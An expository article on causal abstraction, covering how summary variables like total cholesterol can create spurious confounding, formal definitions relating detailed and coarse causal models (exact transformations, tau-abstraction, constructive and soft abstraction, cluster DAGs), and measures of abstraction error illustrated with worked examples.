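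The paradox also works in reverse, so real confounding can disappear. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, customers who buy an item on promotion also buy one at full price. Promotions therefore increase both full-price sales and revenue, making them a common cause. Suppose the full prices are again £10 and £2, and every promotional item costs £1. Recorded revenue is now £7 per full-price item, including £1 from the accompanying promotional item. An owner who raises full-price sales without changing the promotions would normally earn £6 per extra item. But if five-eighths of the extra items are the expensive product, the average gain is 10 × 5/8 + 2 × 3/8 = £7. With suitable random variation in the split, the whole distribution of revenue also matches the records, and the confounding is invisible. If both products cost £6, no split could hide the confounding.

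### Repairs and their costs

Splitting the summary is the most direct repair. A model with separate arrows from LDL and HDL to heart disease predicts every row of the table correctly. However, this requires knowing about the components and measuring them, and the components may be summaries themselves, as with LDL, whose particles differ in size. Zhu and colleagues also describe a retailer with thousands of product types in one category, whose managers want a model of total sales because they can't reason about each product separately.

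Alternatively, one can restrict the actions the model covers. If the only available drugs raise or lower LDL and HDL by equal amounts, the model TC → HD is valid as it stands. If they act only on LDL, the total has a definite effect of 2, but the passive slope is still 1/2, so the model must include a hidden common cause to fit both. In either case, the model becomes unreliable once someone develops a drug that works differently, and measuring the total may not reveal the change.

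Zhu and colleagues prefer to keep the summary and make the missing detail part of the intervention. Under their definition, an intervention that sets a summary to some value also specifies a probability distribution over the detailed states with that value. The effect is then well defined because one can compute it from the detailed model. The choice they call natural uses the distribution that normally accompanies that value, as the first shop owner did. They prove that if the detailed cause and effect are unconfounded, the summaries are also unconfounded under this choice. In that case, a manager can estimate the effect from passive records without knowing the detailed causal model.

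Tsao and colleagues warn against a superficially similar procedure: waiting until the total reaches the desired value by itself and calling that an intervention. If something else influenced both the components and the outcome, this procedure would show an "effect" even where the components had none. The natural intervention avoids this error because somebody sets the components' values, which breaks their connection to their usual causes. Setting them is hard, though, because the retailer would have to draw a sales figure for every product from a joint distribution and then make each product sell that amount.

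The result also depends on the population. Where HDL varies three times as much as LDL, the natural intervention on total cholesterol has an effect of −1/4 instead of 1/2. In longer causal chains, more than one intervention can count as "natural". Suppose advertising affects the sales of many products, and sales affect profits. To set total sales, a company could use the usual product mix for that total, or the usual mix for that total at the current level of advertising. Zhu and colleagues show that the two choices have the same effect on total profit only if total advertising doesn't help predict profit once we know total sales. Otherwise the summary model also needs an arrow directly from advertising to profit.

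People may also have something other than the natural choice in mind. If the shop normally sells 100 expensive items and 300 cheap ones, its average price is £4. Expanding into a new country with similar customers would increase sales of both products by the same percentage, so revenue would rise by £4 per additional item, compared with £6 in the records. Zhu and colleagues note that an intervention like this, which keeps the average price constant, can be the easiest to interpret even though it makes the summaries look confounded.

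Physics sometimes determines the distribution over microscopic states that an intervention produces. In equilibrium thermodynamics, a gas has the same distribution whether somebody has set its volume or only measured it. This helps explain why pressure and volume work well as causal variables while total cholesterol does not. The body has no comparable process that restores a standard ratio of LDL to HDL after every treatment.

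One might instead want LDL, HDL and their total in the same model. A standard structural causal model doesn't allow this, because it permits interventions on any set of variables, including one that sets LDL to 1, HDL to 1 and the total to 5. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) adds logical constraints that no intervention may violate, such as LDL + HDL = TC, and a new operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation without assigning it a value. Suppose someone raises the total by 1 while LDL and HDL both continue to follow their own equations. The three values no longer add up, so we have to disconnect at least one component. If we disconnect only LDL, it rises by 1 and the heart-disease score rises by 2, whereas disconnecting only HDL lowers the score by 1. If we disconnect both, the constraint alone doesn't determine the result. The extended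 model excludes impossible combinations, but the modeller must specify which component to disconnect.

### Summaries that match

The last repair is to look for a better summary. In the cholesterol example, S = 2·LDL − HDL has an unambiguous effect on heart disease: raising S by 1 raises the mean score by 1, however one does it. More generally, let the detailed variables satisfy Y = AX + noise, where the matrix A holds the effects of each X on each Y and the noise is independent of X. Summarise the causes by the weighted sum aᵀX and the outcomes by bᵀY. The first sum has a well-defined effect on the second exactly when

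bᵀA = c·aᵀ

for some number c, which is then the size of the effect. For two plain averages, this means that every column of A must have the same sum.

Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018) apply this kind of reasoning to processes that unfold over time in *Structural Causal Models for Macro-Variables in Time-Series*. They consider two quantities that follow a simple linear model from one moment to the next, and ask when one can speak of the effect of X on Y without mentioning particular times. For example, let X_t be the heat supplied to a room in hour t, and let its temperature above the outside air follow

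Y_{t+1} = Y_t/2 + X_t + noise.

An extra unit of heat raises the temperature by 1 after an hour, by 1/2 after two hours, by 1/4 after three, and so on. The total heat supplied during the day has no well-defined effect on the temperature at six in the evening, because heat supplied at five raises that temperature twice as much as heat supplied at four. A weighted total, in which each hour's heat counts half as much as the next hour's, does have a well-defined effect. If the outcome is the sum of all later temperatures, the unweighted total also has one, because each unit of heat adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 to that sum whenever it arrives.

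Janzing and colleagues show that the relation is simpler for frequencies. If the heating follows a regular wave, the temperature settles into a wave with the same frequency, and the ratio of their sizes depends only on that frequency. Raising the heating by a constant 1 unit eventually raises the temperature by 2, whereas heating that alternates between +1 and −1 every hour makes the temperature alternate between +2/3 and −2/3. The strength of a given frequency in X therefore has a well-defined effect on the strength of the same frequency in Y.

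A matching summary is only as reliable as our knowledge of the detailed effects in A, which we usually need to find its weights. It is also specific to an outcome. For example, 2·LDL − HDL has no definite effect on a disease that HDL alone causes. The quantities that match may also be of little use to people. Changing a pure frequency, for example, requires adjusting the heating in a coordinated way in every hour, because the frequency extends over the whole history of the process.

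## Formal conditions for one causal model to abstract another

The weighted sum 2·LDL − HDL has the same effect on heart disease however someone changes it. Causal abstraction extends this requirement from a single effect to a whole model. A high-level model is an abstraction of a low-level one if intervening in the low-level model and then summarising the outcome gives the same result as summarising the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model. For a heated gas, changing the motion of every molecule and then computing the pressure must give the same pressure as raising the temperature in a model that contains only temperature and pressure.

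### Exact transformations

The definition that Rubenstein and colleagues gave in 2017 uses two maps. The abstraction map τ turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model, and the intervention map ω turns each intervention on the low-level list into one on the high-level list. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model if

τ(P_L under i) = P_H under ω(i), for every low-level intervention i on the list.

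Here P_L and P_H are the distributions of the low-level and high-level variables, and τ(P_L) is the distribution of the summaries when the low-level state follows P_L. The lists of interventions normally include the null intervention, which leaves the model unchanged.

The map ω must also be surjective and preserve the order of interventions. Surjective means that every high-level intervention on the list is the counterpart of at least one low-level intervention. One intervention comes before another if the second sets the same variables to the same values and possibly sets further variables. Whenever one low-level intervention comes before another, their high-level counterparts must be in the same order.

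Without the second condition, the equation can hold for a nonsensical pairing of interventions. Let X₁ be random, let X₂ always equal −X₁, and let X₃ := X₁ + X₂ + noise. In the high-level model, S replaces X₁ + X₂ and has the same distribution as X₁, and Y := S + noise. With no intervention in the low-level model, the sum is always 0, which matches do(S = 0). Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum vary as X₁ does, which matches the null intervention in the high-level model. All the distributions match, even though the null intervention in the low-level model is paired with do(S = 0) and an actual intervention is paired with the null intervention.

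Rubenstein and colleagues show that pairing the null interventions with each other is not enough. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ is random, and the high-level variable S is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes S equal 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes S equal 0. In the low-level model, the second intervention adds to the first. In the high-level model, the two interventions become do(S = 1) and do(S = 0), which contradict each other, so someone would have to undo the first before carrying out the second.

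Exact transformations can be chained, so a researcher can simplify a model in stages. Two simple stages are to drop variables that affect nothing else and, in an acyclic model, to drop variables on which nobody intervenes. Another is to replace a process that unfolds over time with its final state. For example, suppose that each hour the temperature of each of two adjoining rooms becomes half the other room's previous temperature plus a constant contribution from its own heater:

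X_{t+1} := Y_t/2 + E₁ and Y_{t+1} := X_t/2 + E₂.

The temperatures settle at values that satisfy X = Y/2 + E₁ and Y = X/2 + E₂. If both heaters contribute 3 degrees, both rooms settle at 6 degrees. If someone permanently holds the first room at 10 degrees, the second settles at 8, which matches the equation for Y. The final-state model contains a loop, although no cause in the detailed model comes after its effect. Rubenstein and colleagues use this result to explain what a causal model with a loop can mean.

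### When averages have a valid model

Suppose that two causes affect two outcomes:

Y₁ := X₁ + 2X₂ + N₁ and Y₂ := 2X₁ + X₂ + N₂.

In matrix form this is Y = AX + N with A = [[1, 2], [2, 1]]. Both columns of A sum to 3, so each unit of X₁ or X₂ adds 3 to the total of the Y's. The averages therefore satisfy

mean Y = 3·mean X + mean N.

Different ways of setting the mean of X to 1 confirm this:

| X₁, X₂ | Mean X | Y₁, Y₂ without noise | Mean Y without noise |
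|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| 3, −1 | 1 | 1, 5 | 3 |

If the last entry of A were 3 instead of 1, the columns would sum to 3 and 5, and the same three interventions would give means of 4, 5 and 2. No single equation for mean Y in terms of mean X could then be right for all three interventions. Total cholesterol fails because its components have coefficients 2 and −1, so the columns of its one-row matrix have different sums.

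In general, with n causes, m outcomes and columns that all sum to a, the coefficient is a·n/m. Rubenstein and colleagues write a/m, which would give 3/2 in this example, while Beckers and Halpern give the correct coefficient.

Here too, whether the transformation is exact depends on the list of interventions, which includes setting all the X's, all the Y's, both groups or neither, but not setting X₁ alone. If only X₁ is set, the mean of X still varies with X₂, whereas any hard intervention in the high-level model holds at least one average constant. No high-level intervention matches setting X₁ alone, so adding it to the list would make the transformation inexact.

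### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in several steps, each to rule out a pair of models that clearly do not describe the same system.

Their first example involves two unrelated models, which could describe a boiler and an election. Suppose that neither model allows any intervention except the null one, and that the noise in each always takes the same values. The boiler is then always in one state, and the election always has one result. Let τ map every state of the boiler to that result. The election model is then an exact transformation of the boiler model, and a similar map in the other direction makes the converse true.

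Beckers and Halpern respond by defining a *uniform transformation*, in which every distribution of the low-level noise must have a high-level noise distribution that makes the transformation exact. For example, suppose the low-level model has Y := X, the high-level model has Y := X², and τ leaves both values unchanged. The models agree as long as X is always 0 or 1. If the noise distribution allows X = 2, however, the low-level model gives Y = 2 and the high-level model gives Y = 4.

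If the list of interventions is countable, a uniform transformation is equivalent to a case-by-case match. There must be a map τ_U from low-level noise values to high-level ones such that

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every noise value u and intervention i, where M(u, i) is the state that the model reaches. The two routes must then agree for each individual case as well as for the distribution over cases.

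This step does not exclude Beckers and Halpern's pair of unrelated models, although they say it does. A τ that maps every boiler state to one election result still satisfies their definition, because the election model can produce that result whatever the boiler's noise. Only their later requirement that τ reach every high-level state rules this τ out.

This example shows why ω should not be a free choice. In one model, a switch controls a lamp, and the only allowed interventions turn the switch on or off. In the other, the switch and the lamp are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both on or both off. The switch and the lamp agree under every allowed intervention in both models. Let τ be the identity, and let ω translate "set the switch" into "set both" and vice versa. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only one has a causal arrow. Beckers and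 Halpern point out that this involves no error about the allowed interventions. But it is odd for ω to turn an intervention on one variable into an intervention on two when τ leaves every variable unchanged.

Their remedy is to derive ω from τ:

1. Take a low-level intervention and collect all the states compatible with it, meaning those in which the variables it sets have the values it gives them.
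2. Apply τ to each of these states.
3. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise there is none.

When τ changes nothing, this rule pairs setting the switch with setting the switch, and the two models then disagree about the lamp.

In a third example, the "high-level" model is more detailed than the low-level one. Take any model and add a variable X* that influences all the others. When X* = 1, the other variables behave as before, and when X* = 0, they behave arbitrarily. Let τ copy the original state and add X* = 1. The enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, even though its behaviour when X* = 0 is invented. To exclude such cases, Beckers and Halpern require τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state corresponds to at least one low-level state.

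A *τ-abstraction* combines these changes. The map τ must be surjective, some surjective noise map must satisfy the case-by-case equation, and the high-level list must contain exactly the counterparts of the interventions in the low-level list. The definition requires neither a noise distribution nor a separate choice of ω.

A modeller can still make a τ-abstraction easier to achieve by keeping the lists of interventions short. *Strong* τ-abstraction prevents this by requiring the low-level list to contain every intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and the high-level list to contain every possible high-level intervention.

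### When the strong definition is too strict

Beckers and Halpern show that the strong definition of abstraction excludes a standard and useful summary of an object in the Earth's gravitational field. The low-level variables are the object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and none of them affects the others. The high-level variables are its kinetic energy, mv²/2, and its potential energy, 9.81mh.

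The problem arises when an intervention sets only the mass. Velocity and height can still give the two energies any values, so the rule for deriving ω pairs this intervention with the high-level null intervention. But the energies depend on which mass is set. With v = 1 and h = 1, a mass of 1 gives energies of 0.5 and 9.81, and a mass of 2 gives 1 and 19.62. The high-level null intervention cannot produce both results from the same noise. The summary is a τ-abstraction if the allowed low-level interventions are only the null intervention and those that set all three variables.

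The averages have the same problem. If X₁ is fixed at 5, the mean of X can still take any value, depending on X₂, so the rule again pairs the intervention with doing nothing. Beckers and Halpern class the averaging model as a strong abstraction, but this is correct only if the list of low-level interventions excludes those on only part of a group.

Another of their examples fails to be a strong abstraction because the high-level variables constrain each other. A picture has 100 × 100 black or white pixels, and the high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the picture, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, for example, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too. An intervention can set both counts together, but it cannot set one and leave the other free to take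 any value. The high-level model can still be a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions are those that set both counts.

### Constructive abstraction

In both the energy and pixel examples, a low-level variable contributes to two high-level variables. *Constructive abstraction* excludes this sharing. It is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty group that the high-level model ignores. The value of each high-level variable is a function of the values of the variables in its group alone.

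In Beckers and Halpern's voting example, a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements, which influence 99 voters. The voters form three groups of 33, and those in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, replaces the individual votes with three group totals, and replaces the total vote with a variable for which side won. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting the group's total. Setting a single vote to "yes" has no counterpart in the high-level model, because it rules out a total of 0 but leaves every total from 1 to 33 possible.

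*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes constructive abstraction as the most common type. Beckers and Halpern expected it to be the most useful type in practice. They conjectured, but did not prove, that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from some minor technical conditions.

Constructive maps can also connect models of individual cases, but the resulting model may break the usual rules. Ibeling and Icard study this in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) using *potential outcomes*, the values a variable would take for a particular person under different treatments. One example merges several doses of aspirin into a single value, "took aspirin". This is harmless if every dose would have the same result for each person, which medical statisticians often assume.

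Suppose instead that someone takes 300 mg and has a headache, but would have had no headache if a doctor had given them 600 mg. After both doses are merged into "aspirin", this person took aspirin and has a headache, but would have had none if a doctor had given them aspirin. No structural causal model allows this, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. The merger is possible only if the detailed model does not define the outcome of the doctor giving 300 mg. If it does, "giving aspirin" would need two different results, so no high-level model exists. Ibeling and Icard prove that every potential-outcome model, including those that break this rule, is a constructive abstraction of one that a structural causal model can represent. An apparent violation may therefore mean only that the variables are too coarse.

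### Soft interventions

The definitions so far cover only hard interventions. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends them to soft interventions and shows that an intervention can be soft at one level and hard at the other.

In one example, the low-level model multiplies two integers, and the high-level model represents only whether each number is even. A product is even when at least one factor is, so the high-level equation is Y₃ := Y₁ or Y₂. Doubling the second integer is a soft intervention in the low-level model, because the integer still varies, but a hard one in the high-level model, because the doubled integer is always even.

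The reverse happens in a model that adds two binary digits. The low-level model computes the two digits of the sum separately, and the high-level model stores the sum as one number from 0 to 3. Fixing the last digit of the sum at 1 is a hard intervention on the low-level model. The first digit still depends on the inputs, so the high-level equation changes from Y₃ := Y₁ + Y₂ to Y₃ := 2Y₁Y₂ + 1. Under the new equation, 0 + 0 gives 1 and 1 + 1 gives 3.

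Soft interventions make ω ambiguous when some combinations of values never occur. Suppose two integers are never both odd, and a soft intervention replaces the equation for a third number with their sum. The correct high-level rule is that the sum is even when both numbers are even or both are odd. But the rule "the sum is even only when both numbers are even" gives the same results in every case that occurs. Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the equations to agree for all combinations of values, including those that never occur. Two odd numbers have an even sum, so only the first rule meets this requirement.

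This stricter definition, *soft abstraction*, gives a formula for the new high-level equation:

g_Y(y, u) = τ_Y(F(τ⁻¹(y), τ_U⁻¹(u))).

To use it, a researcher chooses any low-level state and noise values whose summaries are y and u. The researcher then applies F, the low-level equations after the intervention, to the group of variables behind Y, and summarises the result with τ_Y, the part of τ that computes Y. If the high-level model is a soft abstraction, every choice of these values gives the same answer, so the researcher can calculate ω without trying out candidate interventions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) extends the range of interventions further. It keeps the exact transformation as its definition of abstraction and combines it with "parametric" interventions, of which soft interventions are a special case.

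### Maps between variables and between graphs

A constructive τ combines two decisions: which low-level variables belong together, and which of their values to merge. In 2020 Eigil Rischel proposed a definition, the α-abstraction, that states these decisions separately. As Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) explain in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, it has three parts:

- a set of relevant low-level variables;
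- a map φ that assigns each of them to a high-level variable;
- for each high-level variable, a function that computes its value from the values of its group.

Consistency separately requires that intervening on whole groups and then abstracting give the same distribution as abstracting and then intervening. A map that fails this requirement can still be an α-abstraction with measurable error. Schooltink and Zennaro show that α-abstraction is equivalent to constructive abstraction if every low-level state can arise from some noise values. The averages show that this equivalence holds only if constructive abstraction excludes interventions on part of a group.

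Researchers who know only the causal graph can use a *cluster DAG*, a graph whose nodes are groups of variables. An arrow runs from one group to another if any member of the first has an arrow to a member of the second, and a two-headed arrow connects two groups if a hidden common cause affects a member of each. The result must not contain a loop. If X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, grouping the X's and the Y's would create arrows in both directions, so no cluster DAG with these two groups exists.

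Schooltink and Zennaro prove that cluster DAGs correspond to consistent α-abstractions that use every variable and merge no values. Treating the pair (LDL, HDL) as one cause of heart disease is always valid, because the pair keeps both values. But a cluster DAG cannot show that adding the two values together loses information about their effect, because adding them merges different pairs into the same total.

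The requirement to use every variable can also cause problems. In Schooltink and Zennaro's example, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. A researcher who cannot measure tar still has to put it in a group. Grouping it with smoking prevents independent interventions on smoking and pollution. Grouping it with lung cancer creates an arrow from the cancer group to shortness of breath. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore introduce *partial* cluster DAGs, which can omit variables. Without tar, smoking and pollution each have arrows to both illnesses, and a two-headed arrow between the illnesses represents their omitted common cause.

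### Abstraction as a relation between queries

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, say that the field has no unified formalism and no agreement about which definition suits which situation. They propose a common language from category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They treat a causal model as a set of components together with a set of *queries*, such as "what is the distribution of the outputs if someone sets these variables?" A high-level query Q_H and its low-level counterpart Q_L must satisfy

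Q_H ∘ τ = τ ∘ Q_L,

where the map on the right of each ∘ acts first. Summarising the inputs and then answering the high-level query must give the same result as answering the low-level query and then summarising. Category theorists call a family of maps that satisfies such an equation for every query a *natural transformation*.

This approach distinguishes abstractions by the direction in which they map queries. An *upward* abstraction maps each low-level intervention to a high-level one, as ω does in an exact transformation. A *downward* abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level one. Lorenz and Tull argue that constructive abstraction is more fundamentally downward, since setting a high-level variable corresponds to setting its whole group of low-level variables. In the averaging example, a downward abstraction needs a low-level counterpart for setting the mean of X, but it doesn't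 need a high-level counterpart for setting X₁ alone, so the difficulty with interventions on part of a group doesn't arise.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger version of constructive abstraction, in which both the answers to queries and the individual mechanisms must match. For each high-level mechanism, some arrangement of low-level mechanisms must give the same result after summarising. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this condition. Their definition does not require the components to be causal mechanisms, so it can also relate a quantum circuit to an ordinary causal model.

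### Several detailed models of one system

All these definitions relate one detailed model to one coarse model, but scientists often have several detailed models that each cover part of a system. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) gives an example from ecology, in which researchers want to model how human hunting and predators affect deer and squirrels. One existing model covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. Neither model includes both hunting and predators, and only the second distinguishes between species of deer.

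An *embedding* maps a detailed model into part of a coarse one. In the example, wolves and eagles become "predators", the two kinds of deer become "deer", and the coarse model omits the berry bushes. Because each detailed model can leave some of the coarse model's variables uncovered, Schooltink and Zennaro drop the requirement that the variable map φ be surjective. To partly make up for this, they require that, among the variables a detailed model covers, causal paths and common causes appear in the coarse graph exactly when they appear in the detailed one. This rules out an extra variable like X*, which influences everything, unless the detailed model already has matching common causes.

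Researchers can also use embeddings to combine datasets. Schooltink and Zennaro simulated 2,000 observations from the first ecological model and 4,000 from the second, and used each dataset to estimate the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. The error was about 0.34 for the first dataset, 0.77 for the second and 0.22 for the two combined.

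No single dataset records both humans and predators, so estimating their joint distribution from the combined data requires an algorithm to fill in the missing values, and the estimate depends on that algorithm's assumptions. Similarly, Schooltink and Zennaro show that several different coarse models can be consistent with all the embeddings. They conjecture that the coarse model's distributions would be unique if at least one embedding constrained every causal and confounding arrow.

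### A change of basic variables

Constructive abstraction requires a fixed grouping of the low-level variables. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, John Wentworth objects that some scientific abstractions have no such grouping. For example, one can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of every particle, or by the density of mass and momentum at every place. Wentworth treats these descriptions as equivalent. A coarse fluid model groups neighbouring places, which gives a fixed grouping of the density variables but not of the particle variables, because the set of particles that contribute to the density at a place changes as they move.

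Suppose a coarse model of three particles in a box records how many are in the left half and how many are in the right. Each count depends on the positions of all three particles, so no division of the particles into a "left" group and a "right" group works for every state.

Wentworth offered the fluid as a counterexample to the conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive. He withdrew it in the comments because the step from particles to fluid is not a τ-abstraction, so it cannot be a strong abstraction. In the three-particle example, one obstacle is that the two counts must add up to three, so changing one changes the other. The fluid therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, but its failure to be a τ-abstraction strengthens the practical objection. Wentworth concluded that τ-abstraction applies much less widely than he had thought.

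He then proposed another counterexample, where a low-level variable determines the order in which the model stores a set of values. The high-level model puts the values back in their original order, so each of its variables depends on that low-level variable. Wentworth believes this abstraction is strong but not constructive, though he did not rule out that some other τ would make it constructive.

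Several of the definitions don't help with the fluid, because an α-abstraction, a cluster DAG and an embedding all assign each low-level variable they use to a single high-level variable, whatever value the low-level variable takes. Wentworth suggests letting the grouping depend on the state, so that particles are grouped by their current location, but he does not work out a definition.

Exact transformations are more flexible, because τ can be any function of the whole low-level state. For the two particles with C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂, setting both positions corresponds to setting both C and D. If the only allowed interventions are these joint ones and the null one, the transformation is exact. But setting P₁ alone leaves both C and D varying, so no hard intervention on C or D matches it. Massidda and colleagues' formula for ω also allows groups to overlap. The groups still cannot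 change with the state, and the soft interventions in their framework cannot create new causal connections.

Lorenz and Tull come closest to a general answer. They formalise "distributed" abstractions, in which a high-level variable can be spread across many low-level ones, and they allow interventions other than fixing individual variables. Changing a fluid's density at one place would then count as one intervention, even though it requires a coordinated change in the positions of many particles.

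## Measuring abstraction error and learning abstractions from data

An exact transformation either holds or fails, so a coarse model whose predictions are slightly off fails in the same way as one that gets every effect backwards. Models estimated from data almost never match exactly. Abstraction error measures how far two models are from agreement, and a learning algorithm can minimise it. However, very different abstractions can have the same low error, so every learning method needs a further assumption to choose among them.

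### The distance between two routes

For a low-level intervention i, the abstraction error is the distance between the results of the two routes, intervening before summarising and summarising before intervening:

error(i) = D(τ(P_L under i), P_H under ω(i)),

where D is a distance between distributions. The error of the whole abstraction is the largest or the average error over the interventions on the list.

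In a model from *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022), stress affects smoking and cancer, and smoking affects cancer. One person in five is under stress. The risk of cancer is 10% for non-smokers and 60% for smokers, and stress adds 10 percentage points to either. The overall risk would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 if nobody smoked and 0.62 if everybody did. The high-level model leaves out stress and gives risks of 0.20 and 0.70.

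| Intervention | Risk, low-level model | Risk, high-level model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody smokes | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.077 |
| Everybody smokes | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.060 |

The largest error is 0.077 and the average is about 0.069, measured by the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. This distance is the square root of the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their average. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions that never overlap. Both rows have a gap of 8 percentage points, but their errors differ because this distance gives more weight to a gap between probabilities near 0 or 1.

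The choice between the largest and the average error matters when mistakes are rare. If a model has an error of 0.8 on one intervention in 100 and no error on the rest, its largest error is 0.8 and its average error is 0.008. The largest error bounds the error on every intervention on the list. The average is easier to estimate from a sample, but it depends on how often each intervention comes up.

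Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern introduced *approximate abstraction* in 2020. In the version that *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* uses, the two models share the same noise u, and d is a distance between individual states. The high-level model is an approximate transformation with tolerance η if

average over i and u of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(u, ω(i))) ≤ η.

Comparing states is stricter than comparing distributions. If each model's outcome is a separate fair coin toss, the distributions are identical but the outcomes differ half the time. This difference matters only for counterfactual questions.

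### Errors across several levels

Eigil Rischel proposed the Jensen–Shannon distance because it limits how errors build up when a researcher simplifies a model in stages. He and Sebastian Weichwald developed this property further in 2021. If model B abstracts model A with an error of 0.05, and model C abstracts B with an error of 0.03, then C abstracts A with an error of at most 0.08. This bound holds because the distance obeys the triangle inequality and because summarising two distributions in the same way cannot move them further apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't guarantee this bound.

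Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that in a causal chain from smoking to tar to cancer, the errors for the two links do not determine the error for smoking's effect on cancer. One therefore has to check every pair of non-overlapping sets of high-level variables, with one set as the target of the intervention and the other as the outcome. Ten variables give 57,002 such pairs. Checking only how each variable responds to its direct causes takes at most ten comparisons but leaves the longer-range effects unchecked.

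### Consistency and lost information

A high-level model with one variable that always has the same value makes no mistakes, because any intervention followed by the summary gives that value. Its abstraction error is 0, and it is useless. Zennaro and colleagues therefore proposed minimising

abstraction error + λ × information loss,

where λ sets the relative importance of the two terms. To compute the information loss, they take the high-level model's passive distribution and share out the probability of each high-level state equally among the low-level states it could stand for. The loss is the distance between this reconstruction and the real low-level distribution. They computed both terms for several abstractions of the smoking model:

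| High-level model | Abstraction error | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risks, 80% of people smoke | 0 | 0.44 |
| The same model with the values of both variables swapped | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Correct risks, 20% of people smoke | 0 | 0.24 |
| A single constant | 0 | 0.37 |

In the low-level model, 24% of people smoke. The model in the top row predicts the effect of smoking perfectly but loses more information than the constant, because it has the wrong proportion of smokers. Swapping the values, so that "smoker" means non-smoker and "cancer" means no cancer, brings the proportions closer to the real ones but makes the effects less accurate. If λ is 2, the swapped version scores 0.84 and the correct one 0.88, so the algorithm would choose the swapped version. This measure of information loss is therefore better suited to predicting passive data than to predicting the effects of actions.

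The four measures in the 2023 paper all concern interventions. They differ in where one chooses the intervention and where one compares the outcomes:

| Measure | Intervention chosen in | Outcomes compared in |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Low-level model | High-level model |
| Interventional information loss | Low-level model | Low-level model |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | High-level model | High-level model |
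| Interventional superresolution consistency | High-level model | Low-level model |

All four measures are errors, so lower is better. Interventional consistency is the abstraction error defined above. Of the four, interventional information loss is always the largest and its superresolution counterpart the smallest, though ties are possible. Translating from the high level to the low level again requires dividing probability equally among the matching low-level states.

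This equal sharing can hide an ambiguous summary. In Spirtes and Scheines's cholesterol example, a medium total gives a risk of heart disease of 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high. Suppose the high-level model puts the risk at 0.45, halfway between. Dividing the high-level intervention "set the total to medium" equally between the two cases also gives a low-level risk of 0.45, so both superresolution measures are 0. Interventional consistency compares 0.45 with 0.8 and 0.1 separately, and gives an error of about 0.29. Rischel and Weichwald avoid the equal split by having the modeller state which low-level interventions carry out each high-level one. This makes the assumption visible but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

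Zennaro and colleagues also showed in a simulation that the choice of measure changes which abstraction an algorithm learns. A large model of lung cancer included a health index and the risk of car accidents, and a small model contained only smoking and the index. When the algorithm minimised interventional consistency, the two models gave non-smokers nearly the same chance of a positive index, at 0.607 and 0.600. When it minimised interventional information loss, they gave 0.413 and 0.498. But the abstraction learned by minimising information loss was better when the small model replaced part of the large one to predict car accidents. For smokers, the large model gave a risk of 0.766, and the replacement gave 0.680 with this abstraction and 0.341 with the other. For non-smokers, even the better replacement gave 0.427, far from the large model's 0.679.

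### A test on simulated systems

With so many possible measures, it helps to test them on cases where the right answer is known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this for more than thirty measures and ten systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. Each system has a detailed model, an accepted coarse model and a map between them. In one system, the detailed model is a simulated gas of interacting particles and the coarse model is a gas law. In another, the detailed model describes the transistors of the MOS 6502 processor and the coarse model describes its logic gates. They then altered the models, the maps or the operating conditions to make the coarse description wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, they wanted a measure to score correct descriptions at most 0.10 and wrong ones at least 0.15.

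Some measures compared only the two models' outputs, their sensitivity to inputs, or the information in their internal states. None of these reliably distinguished correct descriptions from wrong ones. Measures based on causal abstraction did best and applied to the most systems.

Méloux and colleagues propose their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, which averages the distance between the two routes over randomly sampled interventions. They also disturb the low-level variables that the coarse model omits, which should not change the summarised outcome if omitting them is justified.

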